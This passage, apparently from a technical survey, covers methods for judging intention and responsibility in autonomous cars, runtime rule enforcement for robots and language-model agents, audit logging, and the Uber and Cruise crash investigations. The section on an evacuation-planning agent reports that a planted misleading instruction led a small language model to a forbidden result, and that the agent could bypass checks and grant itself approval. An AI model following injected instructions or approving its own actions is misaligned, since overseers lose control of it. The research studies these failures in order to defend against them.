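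A quotient of 1 would mean that the policy made the outcome as likely as possible. Cano Córdoba doesn't require this as evidence of intention, because a system that aims at an outcome may still fall short of the best policy for it. Its training may have ended early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different environment.

To assess a whole trace, the method averages agency over the states and weights each state's quotient by its agency, so what the car did when it had little influence counts for less. Suppose the state above is followed by one with an agency of 0.2 and a quotient of 0. Average agency is 0.5, and the weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, compared with 0.375 for a simple average.

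In the experiments, results with an agency of at least 0.5 counted as evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient was at least 0.75, and as evidence against it if the quotient was 0.25 or less. All other results were inconclusive. Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds arbitrary and says the parties should ideally agree on them beforehand, with stricter ones for criminal cases than for civil claims.

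The investigator also has to choose which policies to compare the car's policy with. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded those that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since otherwise a car that never moves could serve as the baseline. The choice of policies can change the verdict. If a narrower selection raised the lowest probability in the example from 0.1 to 0.6, agency would fall to 0.3 and the quotient to 0.33, even though the car had behaved the same way.

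### Adding counterfactual traces

Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated crash in which a car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocked the car's view and the road was slippery. The quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18 because by then the car could do little to change the outcome, and the result was inconclusive.

When this happens, the method adds traces in which the car and the pedestrian move exactly as they did but the surroundings differ. Here it varied the slipperiness of the road, the length of the slippery stretch, the pedestrian's caution, and whether the truck was there. It added five traces at a time until the evidence passed the thresholds:

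| Traces analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the crash itself) | 0.73 | 0.18 | – |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 s |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 s |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 s |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 s |

With 21 traces, the method correctly found evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally. Cano Córdoba had programmed it to do so if it got the chance. In a separate comparison, this car reached a quotient of 0.86 after 21 traces, and a cautious car reached 0.14 after 26. A reckless car, which ignored the pedestrian, was still at 0.53 after 100 traces, when the method stopped without a verdict.

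These results show that the measures can rank three drivers with very different designs. Cano Córdoba says a fuller test would compare the quotients with people's judgments of intention. The published definition of a collision also contains a mistake. It requires the car to be within 5 metres of the pedestrian along the road *or* across it, which would include a car 50 metres away in line with the pedestrian. The condition was presumably meant to say "and".

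A more basic problem is that agency rose to 0.50 because the added traces covered drier roads and clearer views than those in the actual crash. In the crash itself, the gap between the best and worst possible driving was still only 18 percentage points on average. The quotient of 0.84 is therefore evidence of how the program tends to behave, while the agency of 0.18 suggests that its behaviour made little difference this time. A regulator deciding whether to ban the program would care most about its tendencies, but a court awarding damages for this crash would also need to know whether the program's behaviour affected the outcome.

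### How far one road user restricts another

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures a road user's responsibility by how much their movement reduces another's options. The measure does not depend on intention or even on harm.

Suppose a robot turns across a pedestrian's path. The method divides the pedestrian's possible accelerations into small cells by strength and direction, and counts a cell as feasible if none of the movements in it leads to a collision within a short time. It then compares the robot's actual move with the move that social or legal norms would lead people to expect:

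responsibility = (options after expected move − options after actual move) / options after expected move.

If the pedestrian would have had 80 feasible cells after the expected move but has only 20 after the turn, the robot's responsibility is (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75. If the robot had stopped and left 100 cells feasible, the value would be −0.25, which George and colleagues call courteous behaviour. A value of 1 means the robot left the pedestrian no way to avoid a collision.

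The calculation uses only positions, speeds and accelerations, so an investigator can apply it without access to anyone's code. For the same reason, it cannot reveal a car's purpose. The reasonable, impatient and crash-seeking cars all made the same move at the intersection, so they would get the same value. The measure also differs from agency, which is how far a car could influence a particular harm, regardless of the options it left to others.

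George and colleagues criticise the RSS driving rules for assigning responsibility without considering causation. But their measure also depends on a rule about which move is expected, because anyone who makes that move has zero responsibility by definition. If the expected move is to continue at the same speed, a car that drives straight at a pedestrian without slowing down scores zero. The paper mentions this simple norm but notes that people expect others to slow down or move away, and it suggests RSS as one source of better norms for traffic.

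### When the car was running under a shield

These measures apply to a decision maker, but a shielded car's actions depend on both a decision maker and its shield. The analysis below is an inference from Cano Córdoba's definitions, not a result he reports. He treats the decision maker and shield together as a new agent, so an investigator can calculate agency and the quotient for the pair. The investigator can also analyse either component separately by treating the other as part of the environment.

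Suppose that in some state the probability of hitting a pedestrian can range from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the decision maker's own policy it would be 0.8, but the shield lowers it to 0.15. With other decision makers, the same shield would keep the probability between 0.1 and 0.2.

| Analysed | Compared with | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | All policies | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Shield | Shields ranging from no intervention to the safest possible | 0.7 | 0.07 |
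| Pair | All policies | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Pair | Other decision makers under the same shield | 0.1 | 0.50 |

To determine whether the car as sold was dangerous, the investigator should analyse the pair against all policies, because only the pair's actions reached the road. Its quotient of 0.06 indicates that the car was close to the safest possible. But this doesn't show that the decision maker alone would nearly always have hit the pedestrian, which matters for judging the company that developed it and for deciding whether to use it without the shield. The investigator can't rely on executed actions to assess the decision maker, because the shield leaves it so little influence that the result is inconclusive, as the last row shows.

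Analysing the decision maker alone is difficult because it may never have run without a shield. If it learned with a post-shield that replaced every dangerous action, it may have had no reason to avoid proposing such actions, and its high quotient would reflect its training conditions. With a post-shield, the investigator would also need a record of both the proposed and the executed action. With a pre-shield, the decision maker only ever chose from a restricted list, so the investigator would have to offer it the full list and see what it chose.

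A shield can also cause harm. Suppose late readings leave it unclear whether a pedestrian is in the road, and the shield brakes hard, raising the probability of a rear-end collision from 0.05 to 0.4. If the investigator analyses only rear-end collisions, the shield could appear to seek them. The investigator should therefore also calculate the probability of hitting the pedestrian with and without the braking. Even then, the investigator may find that neither company intended any harm and that the danger arose from the combination. Cano Córdoba mentions such "responsibility voids", in which a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended, but his method does not cover them.

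If the code is available, soid could help separate the components, because its queries can refer to a program's internal variables as well as its final output. Judson and colleagues give an example of suitable code, a short C program that enforces the RSS limits on acceleration and braking, although their simulated cars did not use it. An investigator could ask what the planner proposed, whether the shield changed it, and whether the shield would have blocked the car under any other turn signal. If the shield would have blocked it under every signal except "right", the fault lies in a specification that trusted the signal, and whoever wrote it has to justify it.

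### Whether apparent intention is enough

Judson and colleagues point out that a court can't replay a person's thoughts, so it infers purpose from conduct. In the same way, an investigator can find that a company released a car whose behaviour was consistent with trying to cause crashes. The company then has to answer for that behaviour, much as an employer answers for an employee. This approach avoids the question of whether a program has purposes at all, which a sceptic could raise to object that none of these methods detects intention.

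This reply works when the finding concerns the program's behaviour, but the finding is weaker evidence of what the company wanted. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. It accelerates to 80 in every slow zone, so its quotient for speeding would be high, although it is programmed to drive at the limit. He argues that the finding is still useful because the car puts other road users in the same danger as deliberate speeding would. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it doesn't justify treating a company that sold a defective camera like one that programmed its cars to speed.

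Cano Córdoba suggests that negligence and recklessness would produce intermediate quotients, such as his reckless driver's 0.53. The misread signs are a counterexample, because that negligent error produces a high quotient. The quotient measures where behaviour falls between avoiding an outcome and pursuing it, and a mistaken belief can push behaviour towards either end.

Counterfactual queries are better at detecting this kind of error because they start from what the software registered. If the log records a limit of 80, an investigator can change it to 30 and ask whether the car would have slowed down. Slowing down would suggest that the camera was at fault, and failing to slow down would suggest that the car ignores speed limits. The investigator would still need evidence from outside the program, such as emails and test reports, to establish whether the company knew about the fault.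 Judson and colleagues leave open how courts should weigh an apparent purpose caused by a software fault against documents showing that the company intended the opposite.

### Programs too large for the solver

Another objection, which the evidence so far supports, is that the programs most in need of investigation are too large for these methods. Judson and colleagues tested soid on small learned driving models and a decision tree. They left deep neural networks to future work and suggest adding solvers designed for them. The method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues requires the car's program to be a policy for their model, which had about 120,000 states. They say a neural network would first have to be translated into such a policy, at least for the relevant states.

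Investigators can fall back on testing, which works with a program of any size, by running the network in many counterfactual situations and recording what it does. If the car waits in even one of them, that answers both the "might" and the "would" question, but if it never waits, testing cannot prove that it would have entered in every case. If it enters in all of 3,000 randomly chosen situations, the investigator can be 95% confident that it would wait in fewer than 0.1% of all such situations. That may be enough for a civil claim, but the remaining situations could include the one that matters, such as one where a rare signal would have made the car stop.

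Sampling can also estimate the actual policy's probability of causing harm. The intention quotient additionally requires the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, which still have to come from a model of the traffic. The quotient is therefore less exact for a large network, and its accuracy also depends on how well the traffic model matches the road where the crash happened.

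## Prototypes that join rules, enforcement and records

An investigator needs records and a written rule to judge them against, and both must exist before any harm occurs. Several research teams have built prototypes that use one set of rules for at least two of three purposes: proof, runtime checking and record-keeping.

### A robot arm for space debris

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) combines proofs and runtime monitors for a spacecraft that captures debris. The spacecraft has a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper. Its software turns the camera image into a 3D point cloud, finds a good place to grip the target's engine nozzle, and moves the arm there. The software already existed when the team wrote its formal requirements.

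The team started with two requirements. The spacecraft must grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target. They then derived more specific requirements, for a total of 20. For example, the camera must be at least 0.5 metres from the target, and the gripper must apply a force of 180 newtons on contact. The team entered each requirement in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic. The translated requirements guided both the proofs and the monitors.

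The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for the proofs. A programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and the verifier automatically checks that the second condition always follows from the first. The researchers modelled two components of the original Python program by rewriting them in Dafny, one that filters the image and one that chooses the grasp. They wrote simplified versions of library functions that Dafny lacks. Dafny also calculates with exact numbers, while Python normally rounds them. Because the proofs cover only this model, a fault in the Python code or its libraries could go undetected.

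The model also shows how software can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. For example, filtering must never produce an empty cloud, but the first filter removes distant points and would leave none if every point were too far away. The researchers made it return the unfiltered cloud in that case, which satisfies the requirement but passes on points that the filter should have removed. Similarly, if no grasp reaches the ideal score, the model returns the first one on its list. Another requirement is to produce "several" candidate grasps, but in its formal version the number of grasps only has to be at least zero, which is always true.

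The monitors check some of the 20 requirements while the robot runs. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report that the monitors could detect faults the researchers had injected. The experiments also showed that requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation did not always match what the physical hardware could do. This supports testing on hardware even after a successful proof and simulation. The fault tests are weaker evidence that the monitors can detect unanticipated faults, because the researchers chose which faults to inject.

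The 2026 report grew out of a workshop and describes 11 case studies. Two of the workshop's organisers also worked on one of these, the debris study, so the report's summary of it is not an independent assessment. In another case, a runtime monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a person in a simulated warehouse. A third combined runtime monitoring of an underwater pipe-following vehicle with verification of the neural networks that interpret its sonar images. The report says that assurance for autonomous systems remains an unresolved problem.

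### Rules with exceptions

A robot that cares for people also needs rules about courtesy, consent and privacy. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Each rule has a default duty and may have exceptions that begin with "unless".

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and meals at a rehabilitation centre. One applies when a patient stops exercising during a training session. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, but the rule has three exceptions. Each exception applies only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are also true:

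| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem from the exercises? | The robot's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on its screen how to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tell the patient the session is suspended and alert a nurse |

The first two rows apply even to a patient in pain. The robot gives the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition, and encourages one who stops early to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that this order avoids unnecessary interruptions, and that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. An investigator would therefore also need to examine that software before judging how the robot treated an injured patient.

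Rules can also conflict with each other. Suppose the robot must close the door if the patient wants privacy and open it if the room is too warm. Before the robot is used, engineers can find this conflict with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a situation in which a set of logical statements is true. They enter both rules and the fact that a door can't be open and closed at once. They also enter that the patient wants privacy and the room is too warm, because otherwise the solver would find a situation without a conflict, such as a cool room. With these conditions there is no solution, which proves that the robot can't obey both rules in that situation.

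Engineers test whether a rule is redundant by having the solver search for a situation in which the robot obeys all the other rules but breaks that one. If none exists, the other rules already require everything this one does. For example, one of the nine rules requires the robot to explain why a patient can't eat between meals, unless the patient's blood sugar is low. A tenth rule that required the same explanation only for patients with normal blood sugar would be redundant.

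In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) name several logics that researchers have used to formalise SLEEC rules, and warn that interactions between rules can have unexpected results. For the care robot, they combined random simulation, which can miss a rare conflict, with an automatic check for contradictory instructions and rules that never take effect.

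### Running the rules on a care robot

The team's system, SLEEC@run.time, enforces the rules in a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. A monitor converts sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules. For example, a reading of 27°C makes "the room is too warm" true, because the threshold is 26°C. An enforcer passes the conditions to a model of the rules, which determines which duty, if any, applies. An executor then translates the duty into tasks, which the robot carries out instead of what it had planned.

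The rule model is an abstract state machine, a set of conditional instructions that have an exact mathematical meaning and that a computer can run. Engineers can therefore check and run the same model, which avoids a gap like the one between the Dafny model and the Python program. They can also replace the rules while the robot is in service.

Four academic experts reviewed the rules in interviews. They suggested changes such as a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. They disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data without consent. Two thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it only as a legal requirement, and the team adopted that view. The method is meant to involve ethicists, lawyers and other specialists, but all four experts work in computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. The study reports no interviews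 with patients or nurses.

The researchers then tested the system in 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it selected the expected duties every time. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the system enforces ethical principles effectively, but the test measured only whether it followed the written rules.

One of those rules appears to contain a mistake that such a test could not detect. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open. The printed rule adds an exception that the robot must do nothing if permission "was not asked". Under the paper's own reading of exceptions, the robot would ask only if it had already asked, so it could never ask at all. The random tests set "permission asked" to true or false directly, so they would not reveal this. The mistake may be only a slip in the printed table, but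 a system that enforced the printed rule perfectly would still fail to ask the patient.

Enforcement took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, including communication over a wireless network. This is fast enough for a robot that waits a minute between exercises. The rule model accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of that time, but its running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. That growth should not matter for this robot, which has 23 clauses.

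The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but without the one-minute rest, because they had not yet implemented time limits on that robot. The demonstration shows that the enforcer can control a real machine, but not that patients benefit.

### Tracing a refusal to a clause

Runtime enforcement can also control agents built on language models. These agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, for example to search a database or send a message. The model's choices are hard to predict, but engineers can make every tool call pass through a checkpoint.

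*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint built for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent must obey rules about where aircraft and patient records may go, which approvals must come first, and what documents may contain. The researchers split each rule into parts about place, time and meaning, and a separate monitor checks each part.

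Under one rule, an aircraft with a protective medical marking must carry nothing outside its medical function. Suppose the agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list to mention ammunition in its free text. Crossing the line would then break the rule, but no single monitor could detect this. The time monitor has a record of the marking, the meaning monitor detects the mention of ammunition, and the place monitor detects that the aircraft is leaving friendly airspace.

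Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The two "presumably" verdicts mean that the monitor relied on a rule of thumb, such as a list of suspicious words. The checkpoint adopts the worst verdict and records which monitors found a problem and which conditions made the clause apply. For the flight above, an investigator could trace the refusal to the protective-marking clause, the earlier grant of the marking, the wording of the cargo list and the aircraft's position.

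The checkpoint tries each action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the verdict permits. In nine scenarios designed to break the rules, each monitor on its own missed seven violations, and the best pair missed three. With all three monitors and a setting that blocks presumed violations, the checkpoint missed none. It also missed none in 400 randomly generated scenarios in each of two domains. The random tests did show that the checkpoint always refused one type of legitimate request, a fault the hand-written tests had not exposed.

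A further experiment measured whether agents could still finish their work. In each of 400 missions, a planner had to deliver a casualty's record to a medical facility without knowing the rules about who may receive it. The planner broke the rules in 77% of missions without the checkpoint and in none with it. Of the missions with a refusal, 80.5% still ended in a permitted delivery. The reasons given for each refusal helped the planner recover. It tried another facility if the place was wrong and asked for any missing approval.

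The drawback was that overall deliveries fell from 100% to 85%. Kekatos and colleagues say the planner abandoned 60 missions because no permitted facility was reachable. They also say that 79 missions had no permitted route, but they don't explain how 19 of those succeeded. Some of the 19 may have involved records that contained no protected information.

The planner in this experiment was a fixed script, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often language models break rules. The team tested a small language model separately, with 12 missions in each condition. When given a planted misleading instruction, the model reached a forbidden result in six missions without the checkpoint and in none with it. Twelve missions are too few to establish a low failure rate, since the 95% confidence interval for missions with the checkpoint extends to 24%. The checkpoint also refused an average of 4.6 calls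 per mission when there was no planted instruction, so it could slow ordinary work considerably.

The researchers later found that some tools could bypass a check and that the agent could grant itself approval. They fixed both faults, the second by recording who granted each approval. A checkpoint can therefore enforce its rules on every action it receives and still fail to control the system.

### What an audit record must contain

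Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing information it should have kept private. They propose five conditions:

| Condition | The auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log lists a database query but not its contents or results |
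| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | The log has no field for human approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can change entries without leaving a sign |

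The third condition leads to a simple theorem. If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can determine from the record whether the system complied. Suppose the rule is "get approval before sending customer data outside the company", and the log contains 10,000 emails but no approvals field. The verdict is "undecidable", and logging another 10,000 emails in the same format would not change it. This differs from a runtime monitor's "undecided" verdict, which later events may settle.

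Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling the field necessary. It is still useful because, before an accident, engineers can list the facts each rule depends on and check that the log has a field for each one.

To estimate the overhead of keeping good records, the researchers used Aegis, a checkpoint that some of them had built earlier. It allows each tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and stores the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the one to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

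Aegis protects its log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Digital signatures let an outsider confirm where the entries came from. Aegis therefore meets the integrity condition, but it only partly meets the responsibility condition, because it records which component acted but not the whole chain of delegation behind the action.

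One of the team's earlier methods hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, which can help investigators identify which agent wrote it if the logs are missing. The signal can't show whether the agents followed a rule, and it can't be used to repair a falsified log.

### Signed histories and data protection rules

A tamper-proof log can still be incomplete. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) addresses this with a design in which only one component can make lasting changes, and it must log each action before carrying it out. A contract lists what the agent may do, a gateway approves or denies each action, and a checking program issues a certificate if the whole record is valid. The record also stores the inputs to each step, so an auditor can replay the run. A replay reproduces only what happened, so the auditor can't use it to find out what would have happened under different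 conditions.

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the probability that an invalid run gets past the checker. Leaving out the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography, it is at most

u + d + t,

where u is the probability that an action goes unrecorded, d the probability that a step uses an input nobody declared, and t the probability of a clock fault. If one run in 1,000 contains an unrecorded action, the theorem can't guarantee an error rate below 0.1%, however strong the signatures are. The proof also assumes that nobody has taken over the gateway or the recorder.

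The prototype ran on a single computer and added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. It rejected every record the researchers had altered, as the design requires. Both researchers work for AlphaBitCore, which developed the system. They acknowledge that a valid record doesn't show that the contract was sensible, so an agent could cause harm and still receive a certificate if its contract allowed the harmful action.

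C-Trace starts from rules that already exist in law. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, formalised four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law:

- **Consent:** the agent needs the person's consent before it uses their data, unless the purpose has another legal basis.
- **Purpose limitation:** it may use data only for purposes declared in advance.
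- **Data minimisation:** it may use only the data needed for those purposes.
- **Erasure:** after a person asks for deletion, it must not disclose their data again.

The third rule, for example, requires that

data in the call ⊆ data needed for its purposes.

Suppose a shop's agent needs an email address and an order number to issue a refund. If it also includes the customer's date of birth, the call contains data the refund doesn't require, so the monitor blocks the call or removes the date of birth.

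The researchers wrote the rules in three languages, one for the live monitor, one for auditors and one for an independent verification tool. The live monitor's results matched those of the auditors' version on all 720 test runs and those of the verification tool on all 400. This is good evidence that the team translated the rules consistently, but all three versions could share the same misreading of the law. When a language model was used to identify violations from the text of the GDPR, its results matched the team's test in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent.

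The monitor took a median of 1.8 microseconds to check an event. Recognising personal data in ordinary language is harder. When every label was correct, the monitor blocked all the violations in the tests and no legitimate requests. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the labels, it missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the rule and the agent. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, it blocked up to 16% of legitimate conversations.

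### Who wrote the rules and who checked them

The prototypes rely on different mixtures of proof and testing:

| Prototype | What the researchers proved | What they tested | Who wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris grasping | A model of two software components | Monitors, in simulation and on hardware | The research team, including engineers |
| SLEEC@run.time | No theorem about the robot | Nine rules in simulation, one on a robot | The research team, with expert comments |
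| Evacuation checkpoint | A limit on what one kind of formula can express | Simulated missions | The research team |
| Aegis | No theorem about Aegis | Selected attacks and harmless calls | Whoever configures it |
| Proof of Execution | Soundness under stated assumptions | Altered records on one computer | Whoever writes the contract |
| C-Trace | No theorem about the agent | Four agents in simulated conversations | The research team, from the GDPR |

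The theorem explains why the evacuation checkpoint needs more than one monitor. No single formula in the temporal logic the team used can express "this record can't reach a forbidden computer" for networks of every size, because a route can have any number of links. The theorem does not show that the checkpoint works. When the researchers ran the time rules on an independent program, it found the same six violations as their own monitor. They wrote the other two monitors themselves, and the one for meaning only looks for fixed words.

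In most of these studies, the people who built the system also decided what counted as correct behaviour. That is adequate for testing whether software follows its rules, but it can't reveal a duty the whole team overlooked. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, suggests that language models could help translate requirements in ordinary language into formal rules, and adds that the results would need formal checks. Such checks could catch a contradiction, but someone familiar with the work would still have to notice a mistranslation, such as "several" rendered as "at least zero".

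The records have had even less outside scrutiny. Nian and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system. The evaluations of SLEEC@run.time, the evacuation checkpoint, Proof of Execution and C-Trace don't describe an outside auditor using the records to reach a verdict. An outsider might find that the logs omit something the builders took for granted, such as who set a threshold.

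The speeds are encouraging but not comparable, because the care robot's 76 milliseconds includes communication over a wireless network, while C-Trace's 1.8 microseconds covers only the check. None of the figures includes the time an auditor would need to understand a record.

### Full records and privacy

Records that provide more evidence of a robot's conduct may also reveal more about the people in them. Under one of its rules, the care robot should not wake a patient for a meal during dream sleep, and another clause covers patients at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. To check whether the robot acted correctly, an auditor would need the patient's sleep stage and health data at the time. Checking every night would require a long-term medical record. The robot is not allowed to share such data without the patient's consent or with an unauthorised person, so even an investigator would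 need permission.

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how engineers design records, and acknowledge that full records can conflict with data minimisation. C-Trace can face this conflict because it keeps an audit trace of every event, including those it blocked. If the agent tries to collect a date of birth it doesn't need and the entry includes the full call, the log will contain the information the rule was meant to keep out. The erasure rule has a similar difficulty, because the monitor needs some way to recognise a person's data after that person has asked for deletion.

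Engineers could store less by limiting the verdict part of a C-Trace entry to the rule, the event number, the type of data and the decision, such as "consent, event 9, email, block". This would show why the monitor acted, without revealing the email address. But an auditor couldn't tell from the entry whether the blocked item really was an email address, and wrong labels are the main source of C-Trace's errors.

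Hash chains create a further conflict, because deleting an old entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the data without breaking the chain. The hash should be calculated from the data together with a secret random value, since otherwise someone could identify an email address by hashing likely addresses and looking for a match. But after the deletion, an auditor can no longer replay the run or decide whether it followed any rule that depends on the deleted data.

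To recompute a fairness shield's decisions, an auditor needs each applicant's protected attribute, such as race or sex, which is especially sensitive information. Totals for each group would reveal less and could still show whether the company met its fairness limit, but they would not show whether the shield treated a particular applicant correctly.

Rhodes and Kang mention zero-knowledge certificates, which would prove that a record passes every check without revealing its contents, but leave them to future work. Such a certificate could satisfy a regulator who only wants to know whether the system followed its contract. It would be less useful to an injured person who thinks the contract itself was wrong, because that argument depends on the facts the certificate hides. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but have not established which of these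 would preserve enough detail for an audit. Companies that use any of these methods will still have to keep the records the law requires.

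## Real crashes, legal duties and experiments on blame

Investigations of real crashes cover situations that no designer planned for, unlike prototype tests, in which researchers choose the prototype's tasks and rules. They also show how companies act when their own records could be used against them.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

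| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
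| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, Uber's design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a stationary object, or as traffic moving along the next lane, and did not predict that she would walk in front of the car.

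For most of this time the car had room to stop. Uber limited its software's braking to 7 m/s² and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.8 mph, and it was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. Braking within the limits would then have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

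Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and relied on the operator to act, but gave her no alert. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision completely. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Unlike a shield, which blocks unsafe commands, this mechanism held back braking that could have reduced the harm.

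The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber made the emergency brake available alongside its software after the crash, so these obstacles could be overcome. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency brake avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported.

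Formally verifying the program against its design would not have prevented this death. The software reported no faults and did what Uber had designed it to do, so the error was in the specification. Runtime enforcement could have helped, but Uber had disabled one mechanism and delayed another. After the crash, the records let investigators trace every change of classification.

### The operator's part

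The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for five of the six seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company used to put two people in each car but had removed the second. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and weak safety culture among the factors that contributed to the crash.

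Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### How a safety manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal and stopped in the road, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

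| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's own predictions point to a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
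| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

After a collision, Cruise's software fell back on trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Because the robotaxi had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, it pulled over towards the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 30 metres if her body had not made a wheel slip.

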